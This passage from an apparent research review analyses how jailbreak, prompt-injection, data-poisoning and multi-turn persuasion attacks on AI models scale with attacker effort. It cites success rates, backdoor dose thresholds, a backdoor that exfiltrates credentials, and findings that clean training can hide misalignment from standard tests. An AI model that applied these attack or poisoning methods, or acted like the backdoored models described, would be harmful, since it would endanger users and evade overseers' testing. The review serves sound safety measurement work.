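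Biroli compared two AI judges on the same set of answers, of which Granite flagged 4.4% as unsafe and HarmBench flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample without knowing the judges' decisions, they agreed with 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of HarmBench's. Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests had still not produced an unsafe answer after 10,000 attempts. The barrier model still forecast the curve well with either judge's labels, which suggests that the choice of judge affects the curve's shape less than it affects the failure rate.

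Correcting false positives only after an attack has ended can undercount successes. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once GPT-4o flagged a harmful answer, apart from some extra checks against false alarms. If a person later judged the answer harmless, they counted the attack on that request as a failure, even though more attempts might have succeeded. This made the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off, as if the attack had reached a limit. Resuming the attack after each correction would remove this false plateau.

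All of the formulas above also assume that the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that this was false in an early version of their experiment. One attack used the same prompt every time, and they had set the model to choose its words without randomness, so the attack's 100 attempts were essentially one attempt repeated. Reading the answers didn't reveal the problem, because each was a genuine response from the model. They turned the randomness back on and reran the whole experiment.

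As a simple check, a July 2026 paper recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The typical value in its main corrected tests was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value can indicate a mistake, but it can also occur when a filter blocks every attempt and returns the same refusal each time. Answers that differ by a single word count as distinct, so a high value doesn't prove that the attempts are independent.

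### What developers report

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection attacks, which use hidden instructions, over different numbers of attempts. The table gives results for four Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

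| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from Gray Swan, a security company | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% at 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | A different Gray Swan test | 5.5% at 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | The same test as Opus 4.8 | 2.0% at 15 attempts |

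The Opus 4.5 figures show that some cases are much harder to break than others. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 38% of cases would be broken after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The share of unbroken cases therefore fell from 66.4% to 37% between 10 and 100 attempts, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25. If that exponent stayed constant, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of cases. If it rose, as in Biroli's account, they would break more.

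Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on one test, but the 2.0% isn't comparable with the Opus 4.5 figures because the attacks were different. Anthropic's later models may be even harder to attack this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions.

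No attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in a web browser, either. With no failures in 129 independent scenarios, the true failure rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. More failed attempts would lower that upper limit, but only for similar attacks. Willison (2026) points out that an attacker with a more sophisticated method might still succeed against an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. In a public contest that Dziemian (2026) describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

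OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates for its Sol version of about 0.05% for instructions the user typed directly and 3.77% for instructions hidden in other material. The 3.77% average doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker could succeed. If the model always fails on the same 3.77% of cases and never on the others, the attacker's success rate after 100 attempts is still 3.77%. If the model has a 3.77% chance of failing on each independent attempt in every case, that rate is about 98%.

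## The attacker's computing power and skill

An attacker's effort can be measured by counting attempts if each takes about the same amount of computation. This works when an attacker keeps resending a request with random changes to its letters, but some attacks need a lot of computation before they send anything. In computer security, the computing effort needed to break a system is called the work factor. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*.

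### What one attempt costs

The computation an attack uses can be counted in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Running $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ of them.

The attack the researchers tested that uses the least compute puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, so each attempt takes one answer of about 250 tokens. The one that uses the most is a gradient search, which adds a string of tokens to the request and improves it step by step. Each step tests 128 candidate strings and calculates a gradient, which the researchers count as three more passes through the model. The 131 passes process about 100 tokens each, so one step uses about as much compute as 53 template attempts, and a search of 20 steps uses as much as more than a thousand. If the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the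 model and sends only the finished prompt, the whole search still counts as one attempt.

The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which each attack had succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests. In the rewriting attack, another model revises the prompt after each failure. The gap between attacks is smaller in the study's own totals, because they include a separate model that judges every answer and adds a similar amount of computation to each step of every attack.

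| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 1 | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 2 | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after stage 3 | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Gradient search used 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from model size, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, even if it is no harder to fool. The success rates are better evidence of resistance. Within ten steps, gradient search succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest, while the success rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

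Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage it learned to imitate good answers, in the second to produce the answers that raters preferred, and in the third to solve tasks with checkable answers. The later stages made the model easier to attack. Within ten steps, templates succeeded on 50% of requests to the first-stage copy, 67% to the second and 90% to the third.

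Extra safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. On a version of Qwen3 4B with such training, the success rate of rewriting within ten steps was 75%, down from 98% on the original, but gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient search finds strings unlike anything in that training. Against rewriting, the original model was more resistant at low computing budgets, and the safety-trained version was more resistant at higher ones.

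These curves show the effect of effort alone, since each one follows a fixed attack on a fixed model as effort increases. But every attack stopped after ten steps, so "not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough.

He and colleagues object to using computation as the common unit. Companies don't publish the figures needed to calculate it for closed models, and two attacks that use equal computation can carry very different risks of detection. Someone who searches on a private computer sends the target few suspicious requests, while someone who tries random variants sends many and may hit rate limits or lose the account. On average across five models, an attack called ReNeLLM, which uses a second model to rewrite requests, needed 3.9 calls to the target per request, and Best-of-N needed 42.5. But ReNeLLM also makes many calls to the second model, while Best-of-N makes none. Computation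 is the better unit when the attacker is short of hardware, and calls to the target are better when the attacker is trying to avoid detection.

### Where the curves level off

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on one axis of computing cost. One kind optimises the prompt mathematically, another asks a model to refine it, a third samples many candidates and selects among them, and the last breeds prompts by a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better ones. They fitted a saturating exponential to each attack's success score. In its simplest form, this is

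$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where $C$ is the computation spent, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches and $C_0$ sets how quickly it gets there. The attack reaches 63% of its maximum at $C_0$ and 95% at three times $C_0$.

A fast attack is therefore not necessarily the strongest in the long run. Suppose one attack has a maximum of 60% and a $C_0$ of 10 units, and another has a maximum of 90% and a $C_0$ of 100. After 10 units of computation, the first has reached 38% and the second 9%. The second overtakes the first at about 110 units and reaches 86% by 300, when the first has long been near its maximum.

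In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks that work by prompting a model tended to achieve more success with the same computation than attacks that optimise the prompt mathematically. They explain this by showing that prompting attacks made better progress when both kinds of update started from the same state. Prompting attacks also combined high success with high stealth, so a defender can't assume that attacks needing little computation will be easy to spot. Misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful content, so the relationship between computation and success also depends on what the attacker wants. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, on the safety-trained Qwen3 4B, reaching 50% success with templates took about five times as much computation for the hardest category of harm as for the easiest.

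A saturating exponential always levels off, so a good fit doesn't prove that the attack's success rate has a ceiling. The Best-of-N power law has no ceiling below 100%, and only measurements well past the point where the curve starts to flatten can distinguish the two.

Some measured plateaus are easy to explain. He and colleagues point out that a template attack stops improving when it runs out of templates. ReNeLLM's curve flattens after a few calls because the attack has already succeeded on nearly every request. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a different kind of plateau when they optimised prompts on one open model and sent them to another, Qwen3 8B. The success rate rose quickly, then flattened near 15%. They conclude that the quality of the transferred prompts and the target's resistance set the limit, and that more computation wouldn't have helped. That is plausible, but ten steps of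 search are too few to establish it.

### Skill relative to the target

Attackers with the same computing budget can also differ in skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of an attacking model and a target model, with four methods in which the attacking model plays the part of a human tester. Averaged over the targets, success rose about linearly with the attacker's general capability. Against any one target, it followed a sigmoid in the capability gap, which is the attacker's capability minus the target's. A basic sigmoid of this kind is

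$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(kg+c)}}$$

where $g$ is the gap, $k$ sets the steepness and $c$ sets how easily the target fails against an attacker of equal capability.

The straight line and the sigmoid are compatible. Each target has its own S-curve, and a gradually improving attacker reaches the steep parts of these curves one after another. Averaging many S-curves with different midpoints produces something close to a line. Averaging had a similar effect for image classifiers, where combining many individual thresholds turned steps into an S-curve.

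If the sigmoid holds, attackers of fixed skill, including people, will become less effective as models improve. With invented values of $k=2$ and $c=0$, an attacker one unit ahead of the target succeeds 88% of the time. If each new generation of targets gains one unit, the same attacker's success rate falls to 50%, then 12%, then 2%. Conversely, a model that stays in use for years faces increasingly capable attacking models, so its failure rate can rise even if it doesn't change.

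The forecast assumes that $c$ is the same across targets. Early Llama models didn't fit the general pattern, which suggests that something other than capability also matters, and the amount of safety training is an obvious candidate. He and colleagues, whose results raise similar doubts, used the same small attacker, Qwen2.5 7B, against every target. With 100 calls per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 78.5% to GPT-4o, a far more capable model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, also lists earlier work that found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

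An attacker can also succeed without much skill. Templates and random changes to the text need no attacking model, and Best-of-N succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests across the five targets that He and colleagues tested. The capability sigmoid describes attacks that depend on outwitting the target, so it should not be extended to all attacks.

### Hours of expert work

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time needed rose from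 minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

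Greater capability probably isn't the main reason that jailbreak times rose from minutes to hours, although the rise is in the direction that the capability forecast predicts. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that a model that takes about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse can take about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The time differs by a factor of 30 even though the attackers and the target, and therefore the capability gap, are the same. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. Jailbreak times for the latest models also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

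Companies still differed widely in how well their models resisted jailbreaks in July 2026, when FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. If human attackers are becoming less successful, it is mainly on the systems and topics that companies have chosen to defend.

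Hours and dollars both measure pressure, but these figures only allow comparisons between systems. They don't show how any one system's failure rate changes as pressure increases. One team's six hours on GPT-5.5 is a single data point, so it doesn't show whether a team with three hours would usually have failed, or whether most teams would need thirty. Even if the chance of success per hour were constant, one result of six hours would be compatible with a true average time to success anywhere from under 2 hours to more than 200, at the 95% confidence level. Measuring the change would require many independent teams and a record of how many had succeeded by each hour.

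Expert time is also becoming easier to replace. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Where such a method works, an attacker can use computing power instead of skill, so a system that takes human experts a long time to break is less protected than it appears.

### What the defender spends

Defenders can also use computing power, for adversarial training. Canale measured how the computing power required for this training grows with model size. Canale used an earlier project's public records on Pythia, a family of small language models, here trained to classify text, and registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes.

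The main task was spotting spam, with eight models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% at two checkpoints in a row, with accuracy on ordinary text within two points of its starting value. The attack was a gradient search of 128 steps. Canale added up all the computation spent on the defence until a model met the target, including the cost of finding attacks to train on, and fitted

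$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $B$ is that computation and $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation to defend. Its original training cost ten times as much, because every model had read the same amount of text, so the defence took a smaller share of the total: about 0.3% for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

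Exponents on the three other tasks were also below 1, between 0.35 and 0.49, but the result depends heavily on the training method. When the models trained against a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model of any size reached the target, and the lowest attack success rates stayed between 15% and 35%. The main estimate may also be too low. The smallest model went through up to 60 rounds of training and the largest through 5, which could have exaggerated the compute needed to defend small models. For the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the main estimate is too low.

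Plotting each model's attack success rate as training continues shows how the rate changes with the defender's effort. The 0.60 figure compares models of different sizes while holding the attacker's effort fixed, so it can't show who would win if both sides kept increasing their effort. Canale cites a finding from the original experiments that attackers gain more from extra computation than defenders do from adversarial training. Both results can be true, because the defence may use a smaller share of the training computation in larger models and still lose ground to an attacker who keeps adding computation. The results are also weak evidence about chatbots, because they come from spam filters with at most 2.6 billion parameters, whereas chatbots have to refuse some requests and answer others helpfully.

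### Longer reasoning before an answer

A defender can also use more computation when the model answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them more chance to detect a harmful request. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* cites a 2025 finding by Zaremba and colleagues that more reasoning lowers attack success. Measuring how attack success changes with the defender's computation would require testing one model at several reasoning lengths against the same attack.

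Comparisons between models are weaker evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason before answering and GPT-4o does not. In tests by He and colleagues, the rewriting attack succeeded on 41% and 30.5% of requests to two gpt-oss models, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4o. But ReNeLLM succeeded on 99.5% and 97% of requests to the same gpt-oss models, and on 98.5% to GPT-4o. The models also differ in their safety training, so even the rewriting attack's lower success rates on gpt-oss may have little to do with reasoning.

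Longer reasoning might not stop a persistent attacker. If it cut the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker would need about 690 independent attempts instead of 69 to have an even chance of at least one success. The defender would have to run the extra reasoning on every request, including harmless ones. An attacker might also write prompts that make the model stop reasoning early or reason about something irrelevant. A convincing test would therefore let the attacker adapt at each reasoning length and count the computation both sides use.

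## The number of poisoned training documents

In data poisoning, an attacker slips hostile documents into a model's training data, rather than attacking the finished model through a prompt or an altered picture. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Ordinary safety tests miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

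In this section, adversarial pressure is the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data. Unlike harmful examples in a prompt, these documents change the model's weights, so their effect carries over to every conversation. Measuring how failure changes with the number of documents is expensive because researchers must train a new model for each number they test.

### 250 documents at every size

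Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This would mean that an attacker needs more poisoned documents to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether this is true in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. They trained three copies of each version, 72 models in all. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

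The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was about as strong. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that getting 250 documents into a training set takes 100,000 to 1 million web pages.

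The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution by clean text.

Backdoors also took hold at similar stages of training across model sizes, especially with 500 poisoned documents. The poison was spread evenly, so halfway through training every model had seen half of it. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again varied with the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

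The one exception was that poisoned examples were each less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before updating its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. If so, the number of documents matters mostly because each thinly scattered document adds another update on poisoned text.

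### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so researchers can test more amounts of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the total data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, both for complying with harmful requests and for switching to German.

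For the German task, they fitted the success rate with

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves the rate towards 100%. With 1,000 examples in total, the formula gives 11% at 10 poisoned examples, 47% at 20, 77% at 30 and 91% at 40. This is a smooth S-curve.

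Solving for the dose shows how little the clean data matters:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The formula includes the total number of training examples only as the logarithm of a logarithm, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula predicts the shape of the curve better than the exact number of poisoned examples needed. It reaches 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples out of 1,000, whereas the measured rates passed 80% between 50 and 90, probably because the published coefficients are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

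The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Is there a threshold between 100 and 250?

Souly and colleagues tested no doses between 100 and 250 documents, so their results show that the gibberish attack starts to work somewhere in that range, but not whether the change is sudden. The S-curve for GPT-3.5 Turbo would also look like a jump to someone who tested only 10 and 50 examples.

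The measure of success could also make a gradual change look sharper. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The models with 250 poisoned documents ended with rises of more than 200, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. But perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model's perplexity is 10 without the trigger, and each extra batch of poisoned documents adds 1 to that average when the trigger is present. Perplexity with the trigger then goes from 10 to 27, 74 and 201. The average rises steadily, but the attack counts as successful only from the second batch on.

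The dose curve is flatter in *BackdoorLLM*, a 2024 benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues. The success rate of one jailbreak backdoor rose only from 82.71% with 100 poisoned examples to 87.88% with 400, and most of the gain came by 200. This is consistent with a threshold. The steep part of the curve probably lies below 100 examples, because 100 was already a high dose for fine-tuning and the model went through the examples five times. The figures also overstate the trigger's effect, because in the benchmark's main test of the same backdoor, with 400 poisoned examples, the model complied with 35% of harmful requests without the trigger.

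*Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that the attack's success rate rose steadily from almost 0% to almost 100%. This took about 1,500 poisoned examples on one dataset and 10 on another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that results vary widely over a range of poisoned-example counts before the attack becomes reliable. The attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer on one with 7 billion.

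Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of such a range in *SilentCall*. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they planted a backdoor that secretly sends out the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. But with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Near the threshold, one run at each number of poisoned examples is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold is.

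Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Their best evidence is that the smallest number that succeeded was 750 at every amount of clean data, and that runs with slightly fewer failed even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Their claim that success shows no steady trend with the poisoned share is less convincing, because the proportion of successful runs rose from 0 of 18 at the lowest shares to 4 of 4 at the highest, with one dip small enough to be due to chance.

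The share of poisoned examples affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour, but not so many that it appears in ordinary use.

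### Harder behaviour needs more poison

An attack that makes a model output gibberish only has to disrupt its predictions, and almost any nonsense counts as success. Making the model run a particular command at the right moment is harder, because it has to produce an exact string of text in the middle of an unrelated task.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table shows cumulative failure rates over 32 attempts for a rare-string trigger, measured after all the clean training. A request counts as a failure if any of its 32 answers contained the attacker's command.

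| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 (average of three runs) | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

When the trigger was instead ordinary file paths containing a company's name, 250 documents again gave 0% at all three sizes. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore doesn't extend to this behaviour, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

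The table doesn't establish whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters here, because each figure above the bottom row comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs. At the highest dose, the three runs of the largest model gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. Chance could therefore explain why 50,000 documents did worse than 2,500 on that model. It may also partly explain why 50,000 did better than 500,000 on the middle model, which was trained on a smaller amount of clean text in the 50,000-document run.

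Larger models were easier to poison with the same number of poisoned documents. With about 500,000 of them and the file-path trigger, the average failure rate over three runs was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the poisoned share was also the same. If the trend continues, much larger models might need fewer poisoned documents to show this behaviour, but nobody has measured how many are needed at that scale.

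### Bad examples without a planted trigger

Bad training data can also cause harm that nobody planned. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) measured how this effect depends on the share of insecure code in training data that also includes helpful conversations.

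On standard test questions, the rate of harmful answers barely changed as the share of insecure code in the training data grew. Even with 90% insecure code, it stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The rates were much higher when the researchers told the models to format their answers as Python code, which resembled the training data. With 20% insecure code, they were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%. A developer who used only the standard questions would conclude that training on 20% insecure code was safe.

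The averages also combine questions with different curves. On some questions, harmful answers peaked at a middle share of insecure code and then became rarer, and on others they appeared abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap.

The effect of bad examples depends on which ones are used as well as how many. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to 20%. An attacker who can pick the most influential examples may need far fewer than a curve for randomly chosen ones suggests.

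### Whether clean training removes the effect

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the effect depends on what the clean data teaches. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, more training on ordinary text slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though every version had started near 100%.

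Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But a defender can write such examples only after discovering what the backdoor does.

General training did much less to remove the backdoor in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Their largest model's failure rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after it learned to imitate good answers, 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. Before any of this training, the average rate was only 30.2%. The clean training made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the format in which agents receive requests.

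Li and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on 100 clean examples. The average success rate of backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests fell from 84% to 38%. They report that the rate for jailbreak backdoors fell from 96% to 84%, but the starting figures are identical to those they give for a different task. Their other jailbreak results for the same model, without the clean examples, average 84%, so the fine-tuning probably had almost no effect on jailbreak backdoors.

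Training on clean data can also hide harmful behavior from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave harmful answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code.

Testing for hysteresis in training requires adding bad data, then good data, then bad data again. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using risky and safe financial advice to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples and then resist a second round of risky ones, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again.

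## Rounds of persuasion

When a model refuses a request, the attacker can try again in a new conversation or argue in the same one. A round, or turn, of argument is one user message and the model's reply. Unlike in separate attempts, earlier messages stay in the context, so the attacker can answer the model's objections, and each new reply is based on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier refusals and concessions.

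### Survival curves for conversations

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers follow patients and record when each one dies. Applied to conversations, the event is the first failure, and rounds take the place of time. The survival curve, $S(t)$, is the share of conversations with no failure up to and including round $t$, and $h(t)$ is the hazard in that round (the chance of failing, given no failure so far). A conversation has to get through every round in turn, so

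$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1-h(u)\right)$$

and the cumulative failure rate is $1-S(t)$. With a hazard of 10% in every round, 35% of conversations survive ten rounds.

In some conversations, the model still hasn't failed when the test stops. Statisticians call these conversations censored, because the test shows that the model lasted at least that long but not when it would have failed. Leaving them out would make the model look weaker than it is, and assuming that it would never fail in them would make it look stronger.

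In many tests the hazard falls as the argument goes on. The mixture of easy and hard cases, which also slows the curve for repeated attempts, lowers the hazard even if the model gets no firmer. Suppose half of a set of conversations have a hazard of 40% in every round, and the other half have a hazard of 2%. The overall hazard is 21% in round 1, 7% in round 5 and 2.5% in round 10, although no conversation has become harder to sway. By round 10 nearly all the easily swayed conversations have failed and dropped out of the calculation.

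If every conversation has a constant hazard, mixing them can only keep the overall hazard level or make it fall. A rising hazard therefore means that something changed as the conversations went on. A falling hazard could come from mixing, such a change, or both, and to tell which, researchers need to run each case many times from the start and estimate its hazard separately.

### Two survival analyses

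In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to eight times after a correct initial answer. The challenges ranged from simple doubt to claims of expertise and false agreement. A conversation counted as failed once the model gave a wrong answer.

In a test of a warning system, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight rounds, at round 5.7 on average. If conversations that hadn't yet failed had the same chance of failing in every round, the same number of failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average. The chance of failure therefore seems to have risen in later rounds, which a mix of conversations that fail easily and ones that don't can't explain. Either the pressure built up, or the stronger challenges tended to come late.

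Li and colleagues also conclude that the risk accelerates, but some of their evidence looks unreliable. They rely partly on how well different statistical models forecast survival, and one of those models has a forecast error of 0.000 in round 8, which would mean it predicted the outcome of every conversation perfectly. The calculation may instead have treated conversations that reached the end of the test as if they had failed there.

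They also measured how far each user message moved in meaning from the one before. Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher risk of failure, with a hazard ratio (one hazard divided by another) of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. They report that a larger total shift over a conversation was protective, but this is less convincing. The quarter of conversations with the largest total shift failed sooner, at a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with about 7.8 in the low-risk group. The total also grows as a conversation continues, so conversations that survive longer can end up with a larger total whether or not it protects them.

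The warning system estimated the chance of failure in the next two rounds. It raised an alert before 76% of the failures, typically two rounds ahead, and raised at least one false alarm in 19% of the conversations without a failure. Li and colleagues ran it on finished conversations, so they did not test whether acting on the alerts would prevent failures.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same mathematics to AI agents. Its attacking system splits a harmful task into steps and spends up to ten turns trying to get the agent to complete them. If that fails, it starts again with a new plan, up to ten times. The paper's curves show the share of tasks the attacker has completed after each plan, so each attempt is a whole conversation. Among five agents, Qwen3-Next failed most readily and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least readily.

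Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up its height after every plan, so earlier failures raise the score more. Suppose two agents both fail on 80% of tasks within ten plans. An agent that fails on all of those tasks at the first plan scores 8.0, while one whose failures are spread evenly over the ten plans scores 4.4.

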